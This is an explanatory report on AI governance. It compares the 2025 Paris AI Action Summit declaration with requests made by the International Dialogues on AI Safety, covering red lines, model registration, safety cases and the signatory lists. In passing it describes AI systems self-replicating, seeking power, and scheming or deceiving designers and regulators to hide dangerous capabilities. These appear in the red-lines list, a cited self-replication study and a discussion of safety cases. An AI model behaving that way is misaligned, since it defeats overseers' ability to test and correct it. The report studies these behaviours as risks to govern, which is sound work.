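# The 2025 Paris AI summit declaration compared with what scientists' dialogues had asked for

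## What are the scientists' dialogues and the AI summits?

In February 2025 governments met in Paris for the AI Action Summit, the third in a series of international AI summits, and issued a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. Over the previous sixteen months a group of senior Chinese and Western scientists had asked governments for protection against catastrophe, including compulsory registration of the most powerful AI models and "red lines" that no AI system may cross, but the declaration contains almost none of what they asked for.

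The scientists made their requests through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of unofficial meetings that began in October 2023. The first AI summit opened at Bletchley Park in England the day after the scientists published their first statement, and both series continued after that.

The scientists' dialogues and the AI summits share some terms. Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones of the day. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human control and people cannot easily regain it. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain launched its institute during the Bletchley summit, and by early 2025 the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada had one or something similar, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025).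 As of mid-2024, China had neither joined the network that several of these countries were setting up nor announced plans for a formal institute of its own, according to *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024).

### Track II dialogue

Track I is official diplomacy between governments. Track II dialogues are unofficial talks among experts from different countries, meant to inform official diplomacy. Peter Jones, in *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* (2015), lists academics, religious leaders, retired senior officials and people from NGOs as typical participants. The United States Institute of Peace defines Track 1.5 as meetings where serving officials join outside experts but speak in an unofficial capacity. Jones, an experienced practitioner, thinks it was a mistake to call Track II "diplomacy". He wrote in *Canadian Government Executive* that diplomats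 represent a state, while people in Track II do not and should not try to.

In May 2024 both kinds of meeting were going on at once. American and Chinese envoys held their governments' first official talks on AI in Geneva, while experts from the two countries met in Thailand for the latest round of a longer unofficial series, which DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) previewed. The official talks were not obviously the more useful. Ryan Hass, a former American official, calls them "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast, because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda and the outcome. (Hass takes part in a Track II dialogue on AI himself, so he is not a neutral judge.)

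An unofficial meeting cannot decide anything, so its value depends on what practitioners call transfer, which means getting an idea to people outside the meeting who can act on it. Participants can publish a joint statement and hope that officials read it. They can also brief their own governments afterwards. Dialogue organisers say that both sides understand and expect this, according to Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*. Founders Pledge advises donors, has supported several such dialogues and recommends funding for FAR.AI, the research non-profit that first organised IDAIS, so it has a stake in the method working.

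Some participants have standing in both worlds. Jones explains that organisers want them because officials are wary of ideas from outside the bureaucracy, partly because they fear losing control of an issue, and are more willing to listen to a retired senior official than to a stranger. But a group of such people may produce little that their governments had not already thought of, while a really independent group may have fresh ideas but nobody in government who trusts it. Jones calls this the autonomy dilemma and sees no easy answer to it. He thinks luck also matters, because ideas have the most influence at the rare moments when officials are already looking for a new approach.

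None of this obliges a government to do anything, which is part of the appeal. R. David Edelman, who has taken part with Hass in a seven-year dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing, says that governments keep "total deniability" over the results. Jones (2026) writes in *The impact of Track Two diplomacy on international agreements* that Track II rarely leads directly to an official agreement. Traditionally it has opened channels between parties who were not talking, or given them room to consider new ideas, though he also sees a growing emphasis on using it to advocate norms.

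IDAIS looks more like that newer sort. A classic Track II meeting is private and follows the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. IDAIS ends its meetings with a public statement, signed by name, on what governments should do. Readers can therefore compare its requests with the text of a summit declaration.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

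Four scientists convened the first IDAIS meeting. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua have won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Stuart Russell is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, heads an AI institute at Tsinghua. One purpose of the meeting was to "inform intergovernmental processes", according to FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023).

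FAR.AI ran that first event with the Ditchley Foundation and Russell's research group at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk helped develop it and later founded the Safe AI Forum, which has hosted the dialogues since. The forum started as a project of FAR.AI and became independent in the second half of 2024, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. The forum takes no money from corporate AI labs.

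Most participants in recent Track II dialogues on AI have been foreign-policy and military professionals rather than scientists, according to China-US Focus. But dialogues among scientists have a well-known precedent in the Pugwash Conferences, where Soviet and Western scientists met from 1957 to talk about limiting nuclear weapons, work that later won a Nobel Peace Prize. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* presents IDAIS as a similar effort.

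*International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for organisers published on the same day as the first IDAIS statement, focused on meetings of mainly technical people. Guest, Aird and Heide reasoned that technical problems more often have a right answer that rivals can work towards together. They also expected participants from Chinese institutions to be closer to their government than the Americans would be, as Soviet scientists had been at Pugwash, which Heide had studied for lessons. They thought this closeness might limit what the Chinese side could say.

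Three meetings preceded the Paris summit. The first took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. The organisers call it IDAIS-Oxford and date it 31 October, the day its statement came out, but CHAI's press release of that day, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), places the meeting "earlier this month". Nineteen people signed the statement, warning that future AI systems might escape human control altogether.

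The group met in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, now with Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, and with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) as partner. They agreed on a list of red lines and on the second day presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm" but does not name them, so it is hard to judge how significant their support was.

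The third meeting, in Venice from 5 to 8 September 2024, dealt with how to enforce those red lines, as FAR.AI reported in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). The Berggruen Institute, a think tank, was the partner this time. Policymakers joined for the later part, and the scientists presented their statement to them directly. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, attended and signed the statement.

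Several other signatories had official or semi-official roles, according to the list IDAIS publishes, though some of the titles on it date from after the signing. Karine Perset, who signed the Ditchley statement, works on AI policy at the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed all three statements and served on the United Nations' High-level Advisory Body on AI. Kwok-Yan Lam, who heads Singapore's AI safety institute, signed in Beijing and Venice. Ong Chen Hui, a senior official at Singapore's Infocomm and Media Development Authority, signed in Venice, as did Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the European standards bodies' joint committee on AI.

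They did not sign on behalf of these institutions. In CHAI's list of October 2023, Perset is the only signatory with no affiliation beside her name. Still, a serving Singaporean official signed the Venice statement, which puts that dialogue somewhere near Track 1.5. The Chinese side is harder to classify, because Guest and colleagues describe BAAI, whose founding chairman signed all three statements, as a quasi-government organisation with central and municipal funding.

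No one on the IDAIS list has a current post in the American or Chinese government, or in the British, South Korean or French governments that hosted the summits. The closest tie to the summits was Bengio, who chaired the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment that the nations at Bletchley had mandated (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). More than 90 experts worked on the first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which came out on 29 January 2025. Its foreword presented it as a foundation for the discussions in Paris.

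### The summits

Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had made AI a priority. The summit focused on the dangers of frontier AI and produced the Bletchley Declaration, a short statement of shared concern signed by 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union.

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, which produced three texts. Leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU adopted the more detailed Seoul Ministerial Statement. Companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary pledges to publish safety frameworks before the next summit. China did not join the intergovernmental statement, as *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) notes, but the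 Chinese developer Zhipu AI joined the company pledges. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, had signed the scientists' Beijing statement.

France hosted the AI Action Summit at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. The title no longer included "Safety", and the programme now covered topics from innovation and investment to jobs and the environment. The summit was also much larger than the one at Bletchley, with over 1,000 participants from more than 100 countries, compared with 29 governments and a handful of companies. The Paris declaration, whose full title is "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet", dates from the second day.

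These texts are political statements, and none is legally binding. They are not ratified and no court can enforce them, so a signatory that does nothing afterwards risks embarrassment at most. The wording can still matter, because officials can cite it later and the host of the next summit can build on it.

The host government of a summit normally chooses the theme, decides whom to invite, and sends a draft text to the other governments before the meeting. Those governments send back changes, and the host looks for wording that enough of them will accept. Guest and colleagues recommend a different kind of dialogue, in which scientists reason together without defending a position. They note that a summit host can choose which governments to invite but generally not which people those governments send, and that the discussion tends to turn into a negotiation.

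The host therefore has a large say over the first draft but less over the final text. A sentence that an important government dislikes may become vaguer or be cut, and a government that is still unhappy at the end can refuse to sign, as the United States and Britain did in Paris. Scientists and companies may attend the summit, but they don't negotiate the text. A request from IDAIS gets in only if the host puts it in the draft or another government proposes it, and it then survives the other governments' objections.

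The dialogues and summits up to Paris ran in this order:

| Date | Event | Text |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | IDAIS dialogue, Ditchley Park | Ditchley statement (published 31 October) |
| 1–2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | Bletchley Declaration |
| 10–11 March 2024 | IDAIS dialogue, Beijing | Beijing statement |
| 21–22 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Seoul Declaration; Seoul Ministerial Statement; Frontier AI Safety Commitments (companies) |
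| 5–8 September 2024 | IDAIS dialogue, Venice | Venice statement |
| 29 January 2025 | Publication ahead of the Paris summit | International AI Safety Report |
| 10–11 February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris | Paris declaration (11 February) |

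## What had the scientists asked governments to do before Paris?

In October 2023 the scientists mainly wanted governments to know which powerful models existed and to be able to switch them off. In March 2024 they listed five things that no AI system should do or be able to do. By September 2024 they were describing institutions that could enforce such a list.

### The three statements

The scientists at Ditchley complained mainly that governments could not see what developers were building. They recommended compulsory registration for anyone creating, selling or using a model above a certain level of capability, and the text CHAI published extends this to "open-source copies and derivatives". Governments would also monitor large data centres, track AI incidents, and require outside audits of frontier developers' security and their models' safety. Developers would give governments their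 risk assessments and predictions of how their systems would behave, which officials could later check against what happened.

The rest of the Ditchley plan concerned red lines, which are things an AI system must never do or be able to do, whatever the benefit. The scientists did not specify what these were. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut down the system and every copy at once, and governments would work together to keep that possible. Developers of the most advanced models would have to satisfy regulators, during training and again before release, that their systems would not cross a red line. The Chinese version is a little stronger here because it refers to obtaining the regulator's approval, which comes close to a licence.

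They did that in Beijing. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five:

- Autonomous replication or improvement: no system should be able to copy or improve itself unless a human explicitly approves and helps. Creating a new system of similar or greater ability counts too.
- Power seeking: no system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
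- Assisting weapon development: no system should substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- Cyberattacks: no system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- Deception: no system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other four lines.

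The rule on deception protects the others, since a test is unreliable if the model can fool the tester. The rules on replication, cyberattacks and deception are unusually strict because they concern what a system can do, so a model could breach them without doing any of these things. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), which Stuart Russell co-wrote, distinguishes limits on how people use AI from limits on how AI systems behave. Governments typically enforce limits on people by punishing violations afterwards. For limits on AI behaviour, the paper suggests that regulators may also need to set design requirements in advance.

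In Beijing the scientists put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems would not cross the red lines. The wider international debate on red lines still focuses on this burden of proof, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026).

Registration also expanded to cover both training runs and finished models. The threshold could be an amount of computing power, which officials can estimate before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. The scientists also proposed making each country's access to global markets depend on an international audit of its rules. The Beijing text does not include the immediate shutdown they had asked for at Ditchley.

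The Venice text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), is the longest and most administrative of the three. The scientists proposed emergency agreements between states, a "safety assurance framework" for developers, and funds for independent research. They also proposed an international body to bring together national safety authorities and ensure that every state adopted a minimum set of measures, including registration, disclosure and "tripwires". The statement does not define tripwires, but the word usually means warning signs, agreed in advance, that trigger a particular response.

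The assurance framework depends on the safety case, a developer's structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy. Britain formally introduced the method for its nuclear industry in 1965, and carmakers and hospitals, among others, have since adopted it, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan's *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). A safety case assesses a single system and goes to a decision-maker such as the company's board or a regulator, whereas the safety frameworks that AI companies publish are company-wide policies, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). In Venice the scientists wanted a quantitative analysis good enough to "convince the scientific community". In January 2025, the month before the Paris summit, frontier companies had not yet published any safety cases, according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025).

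### The twelve requests

Between them, the three statements contain twelve main requests to governments.

1. Acknowledge that AI could cause a catastrophe, either because people misuse it or because they lose control of it. All three statements contain this as a warning rather than a demand, but the other requests make little sense without it.
2. Set red lines. The scientists proposed the idea at Ditchley and listed five in Beijing. In Venice they kept the list but wrote that scientists still had to build more agreement on it.
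3. Register the most powerful models, and the training runs that produce them, above a threshold of computing power or capability. All three statements include registration, though only the Beijing one explicitly extends it to training runs.
4. Require independent audits of frontier developers. This request is in the Ditchley and Venice statements. (The audit in the Beijing statement is of countries' regulations.)
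5. Require a safety case before a developer deploys a model above a set level of capability. The term first appears in the Venice statement, but at Ditchley and in Beijing the scientists had already wanted developers to prove that their systems would not cross red lines.
6. Set capability thresholds that give early warning, meaning levels at which a model may be close to a red line. Only the Venice statement has these.
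7. Prepare for emergencies, with incident reporting, a way to shut systems down and an agreed plan. Incident tracking and shutdown come from Ditchley, and the global contingency plan comes from Venice.
8. Create an international body of national safety authorities. This is a Venice request. At Ditchley the scientists had asked only for an "international coordination process", and in Beijing for multilateral institutions with powers of enforcement.
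9. Fund AI safety institutes properly and keep holding summits. This too comes from Venice, where the scientists praised the first two summits for getting institutes started.
10. Spend a third of AI research budgets on safety. At Ditchley the scientists asked this of leading developers, and asked government agencies to fund academic and non-profit work in the same proportion. They repeated the figure in Beijing. The final Venice statement has only "a significant fraction", although the version that Noema printed, which may be an earlier draft, still has a third.
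11. Pay for research on verification, meaning ways to check the safety claims of developers, and perhaps of other states, without exposing their secrets. This comes from Venice.
12. Share the benefits of AI broadly. In Beijing the scientists gave this task to the same multilateral institutions that would enforce the red lines.

The scientists also made smaller proposals. In Venice, for example, they suggested that AI engineers might have a personal duty to protect the public, as doctors do.

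### How the Venice scheme would treat one model

The Venice statement contains no worked example or specific thresholds, but its parts together form a procedure. Suppose a state has adopted the scheme and set an early-warning threshold for biological weapons, which a model crosses if it answers practical laboratory questions as well as a trained virologist. A developer has registered a large training run, and the model crosses the threshold partway through.

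A model that reaches the threshold has not necessarily crossed a red line, because the threshold is set lower to give people time to act. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), a research roadmap, calls the same idea a "yellow line". Limited testing is enough for a model that scores below the threshold.

The developer must then write a safety case. Reassuring test results are not enough, because the scientists thought that tests give only a coarse picture of a model. The developer might argue that it removed dangerous material from the training data, that its filters stop nearly all dangerous requests, and that nobody can steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). It would then have to quantify the remaining risk. If the system is advanced enough, the developer must also describe its organisation, including who is accountable for safety and what incentives the staff have.

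The scientists wanted an independent auditor to check the developer's claims before release, with enough access to staff, systems and records to do it properly. The auditor could, for example, repeat some of the tests or ask engineers whether the filters are running.

Under the scheme, states would make the regular testing and the audits compulsory. They could also require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trains the model further or releases it. A developer that didn't convince the experts would have to stop until it had a better case. But the scientists wrote only that states "could" require this approval, so a government could adopt most of the scheme and still let a developer release a model on a weak safety case.

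If the experts approve, the developer keeps monitoring the model in use, and incidents go into a central database. Automatic checks test whether the assumptions in the safety case still hold. For example, if the developer assumed that a filter would screen every question about biology, the model should shut down safely when someone runs it without the filter. States would try to recognise each other's frameworks, which might save the developer from making a completely new case in every country.

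### Doubts about the requests

The Beijing red lines depend on undefined words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious". Russell and his co-authors at the World Economic Forum think a good red line should be clear, obviously right and the same everywhere. They admit that a ban on advising people about weapons of mass destruction is hard to define clearly, because what counts as useful advice depends on the user's intentions and prior knowledge.

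More exact wording can make a red line a worse guide to danger. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers about systems that automate AI research, which is close to the self-improvement that the Beijing statement rules out. The researchers disagreed about whether red lines were a good idea. One, a forecaster, thought that the more concrete a red line becomes, the more "decoupled" it is from the danger. For instance, a model may reach a benchmark score that is easy to check and still be harmless. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and did not choose them at random, so the interviews are better evidence of which arguments researchers make than of how many accept them.

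The scientists answered that the details would follow. In Beijing they called their list "non-exhaustive" and asked for reliable tests before there was any real risk of a system crossing a line. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that existing systems could already self-replicate. If they are right, it was soon too late to have tests ready for that line. The early-warning thresholds from Venice are a better answer, because a regulator can measure a model against a level set safely below a vague boundary. Somebody has to choose that level, though, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) still describes the thresholds in use as largely qualitative or based on capabilities. The scientists seem to have seen the problem themselves, because at their next meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, they asked for "Global Verifiable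 Red Lines", according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

Another worry is cost, especially that of spending a third of research budgets on safety. For comparison, OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI, over four years. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) models a hypothetical lab that puts 50 percent of its computing into making models more capable, 5 percent into safety and 45 percent into serving customers. If this lab raised safety to a third of its research computing by taking only from capability research, the capability share would drop from 50 to about 37 percent of the total. Gan's baseline assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of the computing behind it, so progress would be about 14 percent slower. The shares are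 assumptions and computing is only part of a research budget, but on these numbers the request looks burdensome but not ruinous.

It would also be easy to evade. Gan points out that safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research, and that real safety work can make models more capable. The scientists did not say what would count towards the one-third share, so a company could meet much of it by relabelling projects as safety research.

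Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who signed all three IDAIS statements, helped design a registration scheme that would require little extra work from developers, in *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024). Developers would report mostly information they already have, such as a model's size, training data and test results, and would confirm or update it twice a year. They would not need a licence, but they would face fines if they failed to register. The scientists had asked for more in Beijing, where they also wanted registration to help governments stop dangerous models from spreading.

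Safety cases could take far more work. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks that if companies build AI that outperforms top human experts within four years, the chance that they will make really convincing safety cases for it is below 20 percent. His standard in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* is a total risk of existential catastrophe of perhaps 0.25 percent. To meet it, a company would need security that could withstand the best state hackers. It would also have to rule out scheming, in which an AI system hides its real aims from the people testing it. Even if most of the evidence turned out well, Greenblatt might still put the chance of scheming at about 3 percent, which is more than ten times too high. The Venice statement gives no number for its "high-confidence" safety case, so a regulator could set a lower standard than Greenblatt's.

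Greenblatt does not expect a company to pause until it can make such a case, since a pause of many years would destroy its ability to compete. He makes an exception for a pause that governments or some other strong coordination imposed on all the major developers. This is a good reason for the scientists to have addressed their requests to governments, though Greenblatt thinks strong enough government action is unlikely in the near term.

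Feakins and colleagues raise a different objection, from safety engineering. They think most work on AI safety cases starts too late, because the developer builds a model first and then argues that it has found nothing wrong. They argue that aircraft are safe because engineers reduced the dangers at every stage of design, not because the aircraft didn't crash in tests. A safety case that comes only at the end can turn into "paper safety", a document that officials rubber-stamp. The Venice scheme partly avoids this problem. The scientists wanted developers to justify a system's design and the way their organisation works, experts to be able to step in before further training, and monitoring to continue after release.

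Concerns about the burden on open models, which anyone can download and alter, were answered less fully. In late 2023 more than 1,800 people signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which calls the idea that only "tight and proprietary control" can prevent large-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst". The signatories argued that public scrutiny makes technology safer and that hasty regulation could concentrate power in a few companies. They included Yann LeCun of Meta, Arthur Mensch of the French developer Mistral and Jean-Noël Barrot, then France's digital minister.

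The Ditchley plan would be hardest on open models. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, nobody can recall it, so an order to shut down every copy may be impossible to carry out. The Beijing and Venice statements do not mention open models. They would ease the burden only by applying the stricter rules above a threshold, which would exempt small models but not the most capable open ones. Registration is probably compatible with openness. Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher who signed the Mozilla letter, also collaborated on the registry proposal by McKernon and colleagues, under which developers would simply report whether a model is open.

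It is unclear who would enforce these measures. A researcher at a frontier company told Field and colleagues that checking compliance would be "a nightmare", and some other interviewees feared that it would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. Several interviewees preferred compulsory reporting to fixed limits, which still overlaps with the scientists' requests for registration and incident reporting.

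The scientists wanted national regulators to do most of the work, and the threat of losing market access was meant to make countries comply. They also hoped that better verification would reduce the need for trust. Auditors could inspect companies, software could keep records that are hard to falsify, and mechanisms built into AI chips might one day verify a state's declarations about its large training runs. In Venice they pointed out that verification methods trusted by both sides had made earlier international agreements possible despite geopolitical tensions.

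Much of that technology did not exist yet, so the scientists asked for money to develop it. The market threat has a more basic weakness, because it would have to work against the United States and China, the two countries that other governments would find hardest to shut out. The scientists did not explain who would impose the penalty on either country. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign launched in September 2025 that all four IDAIS conveners signed, offers a fuller answer. It proposes a binding treaty, national laws to carry it out, and an independent inspection body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, though the United States and China would still have to agree to the treaty.

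## What does the Paris declaration say, and who signed it?

The Paris declaration is a short, general statement about spreading the benefits of AI. The English version, published by the French president's office (the Élysée) as *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has six numbered paragraphs and fewer than 800 words. A footnote limits the declaration to civil uses of AI, which the drafters describe as the approach of previous summits.

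### The six paragraphs

The declaration's first two paragraphs explain why the participants met. They wanted to serve the public interest and to "bridge digital divides", the gaps between people or countries with good access to technology and those without. They hoped this would speed up progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's 2030 targets on issues such as poverty, health and climate. They also wanted a more diverse AI industry and urgent help for developing countries to build their own AI capacity.

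Most of the substance is in the third paragraph. After a list of earlier international initiatives on AI, it sets six priorities:

- Access: make AI more accessible, to reduce digital divides.
- Openness and trust: ensure that AI is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy".
- Innovation: create good conditions for AI development while avoiding market concentration.
- Work: encourage uses of AI that are good for jobs, labour markets and growth.
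- Sustainability: make AI "sustainable for people and the planet".
- Coordination: strengthen international cooperation on how to govern AI.

The innovation priority is so loosely worded in English that market concentration seems to drive industrial recovery. The French version, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), is translated from the English but states more clearly that avoiding concentration supports the recovery. This passage is the closest the signatories came to criticising the large AI companies.

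The declaration then sets out three concrete items. The most ambitious is a "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator", founded by nine countries: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. It would connect existing projects and support them with data, computing power, funding and audits, among other things. The declaration gives no budget or timetable for it. Italy agreed that the EU should endorse the declaration but left open whether it would join the platform, because "there are not enough details about it available", according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025).

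The summit also produced some money and organisation for public interest AI, including a new foundation called Current AI, which Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* mentions. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thought the foundation could help make AI tools and infrastructure widely accessible if it had enough support and stayed independent.

The other two items are for gathering information. The signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, run with the International Energy Agency (IEA), and noted that no earlier summit had discussed energy. The head of the IEA announced that the observatory would open on 10 April and collect data on AI's electricity needs worldwide, according to Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations*. The signatories also wanted a network of observatories to study how AI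 affects jobs, so that governments could better anticipate its effects on workplaces and training.

The fourth paragraph covers governance. The signatories see a need for "a global reflection" covering safety, sustainable development, innovation, international law, human rights, gender equality, linguistic diversity, consumer protection and intellectual property. They also reaffirm their commitment to start two UN initiatives, a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. These are the declaration's firmest institutional promises, but the UN General Assembly had already adopted them in its Global Digital Compact in September 2024.

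The fifth paragraph is on trust and safety. The sixth lists four upcoming events: a summit in Kigali, a UNESCO ethics forum in Thailand, the World AI Conference and the AI for Good summit. None of these is part of the summit series that began at Bletchley.

### What "inclusive", "sustainable" and "open" mean

The declaration defines none of the three words, so their meaning has to come from how the drafters used them.

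The declaration uses "inclusive" mostly about countries. The word goes with access to AI, help for developing states, and a say for many governments and groups in how the world governs AI. The declaration has little about the programmes on race and sex that the word suggests in American politics. It mentions gender equality once, in the long list of subjects for reflection, and uses "diversity" once about the AI industry and once about languages.

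The signatories used "sustainable" in both an environmental and a social sense. They wanted AI systems that use less energy, and the French version describes such innovations as *sobres en énergie*, or sparing with energy. They also wrote of "sustainable growth" in the priority on work, and the phrase "people and the planet" covers both senses.

"Open" is harder to interpret because its meaning changes between paragraphs. In the first paragraph, the drafters wrote of "open AI models", which normally means downloadable ones, but added that such models should comply with each country's own rules. A government that restricts them would therefore not be going against the declaration. In the second priority, the French translators wrote *ouverte à tous*, "open to all", which is about who can use AI. Reading every "open" as support for downloadable models would overstate the declaration's support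 for them.

### Safety and risk in the text

The declaration uses "safety" four times, including once in the name of the Bletchley summit, "safe" twice and "risks" once. Some commentators overstated what was missing. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says AI safety seems "to have disappeared from the official summit documents".

The declaration uses the word "safe" only in lists of good qualities. The second paragraph refers to AI that is "human rights based, human-centric, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", and the priority on openness and trust has a similar list. The fourth paragraph includes "questions of safety" among many subjects for global reflection.

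The remaining paragraph, the fifth, has three sentences. In the first, the signatories agree that the benefits of AI depend "on advancing Trust and Safety". In the second, they commend the role of the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits, which they call "essential in progressing international cooperation on AI safety", and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". In the third, they promise to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity", the only risk named, and to continue work on transparency.

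Information integrity means, roughly, whether people can trust what they read, see and hear, so the risk is disinformation and deepfakes. This may also explain why "Trust and Safety" has capital letters. Technology companies use the phrase for the teams that deal with abuse and fraud on their platforms, a much narrower subject than the safety of frontier AI. The French version doesn't show whether this meaning was intended, because it uses only the ordinary words for trust and safety.

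The declaration's verbs are also weak. It only "notes" the companies' Seoul pledges, which in diplomatic texts means acknowledging that they exist without approving of them. The French translators also weakened the praise for the earlier summits, writing that the signatories "underline" their role.

Transformer's *Leaked*, a news article about an earlier draft, more fairly describes the text as one that "barely mentions AI risks". At Bletchley, governments had warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and expressed special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The Paris declaration does not mention either field, loss of control, or the International AI Safety Report, published less than two weeks earlier.

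### How the governments wrote it

France and India, the co-chairs, prepared the summit around five topics. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) lists them as public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Most of these are easy to recognise in the declaration.

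The working group on governance met for seven months. Its co-chairs were Abhishek Singh, an Indian official, and Henri Verdier, who was France's ambassador for digital affairs. According to their *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, the group had members from 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups. It mapped the subjects that AI governance should cover, to find gaps and overlaps. From the start, its members understood "governance" to include codes of conduct, voluntary commitments and open standards as well as regulation.

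The group then reviewed what international organisations were already doing, relying on the organisations' own reports. It did not publish the review, because its rapporteurs felt they had "neither the capacity nor the legitimacy" to check it, but left it for the UN and others to use. Seven months of work produced a public summary, an unpublished review, and little that the summit could adopt.

In their summary, Singh and Verdier wrote that governments need to act together to stop a "frenetic race" between AI developers from becoming a race to the bottom that loses sight of safety. The declaration does not express this worry, though Singh and Verdier did not discuss catastrophic risk in particular.

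The EU's records are the easiest way to follow the negotiations over the text. EU governments authorised the European Commission to negotiate on 2 December 2024. The Commission showed them drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January and took written comments, then submitted what it called the final version on 4 February. The governments voted in writing, and by 19:09 on 6 February, four days before the summit opened, all of them had agreed that the EU should endorse it.

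Transformer had meanwhile obtained a draft dated 30 January and printed it in full. The body of the draft is the same as the final text, except that the opening sentence has "XX countries" instead of "over 100". The final text repeats the draft's language mistakes, including "take notes of" in reference to discussions elsewhere and "though the creation of network of Observatories" in a passage about learning about the job market.

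One sentence did change for a time. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) reproduces the text that the EU endorsed, with a small update to the title. That text leaves out the sentence about taking notes and instead says the signatories have "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance", apparently the working group's map. The old sentence was back by 11 February, so the EU had endorsed a slightly different declaration from the one that was published.

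The declaration contains little about catastrophic risk, but negotiators cannot have removed the subject at the last minute in a failed attempt to keep the Americans on board, because it was already missing on 30 January. The drafts of 14 and 21 January might have contained more. But President Trump took office only on 20 January, so his officials had little time to influence the draft that leaked.

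### Who signed

Press reports give different numbers of signatories because the list changed and because reporters counted different things. The list that the Élysée issued with the English text has 73 numbered entries. The first 58 are states, but Estonia appears twice, so there are 57 states. The other 15 are organisations, including UNESCO, the OECD, the European Commission, the AI company Hugging Face and the French university Sciences Po.

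The Élysée soon corrected this. The new list, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published with the declaration, has Estonia only once and adds Cambodia, making 58 states. The only organisations it keeps are the EU and the African Union Commission, which bring the total to 60, the figure in many news reports. BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* calls them 60 countries, which is slightly wrong. Jersey Evening Post's *Refusal to sign AI declaration* lists 57 countries plus the Vatican, the EU and the African Union Commission, which also makes 60.

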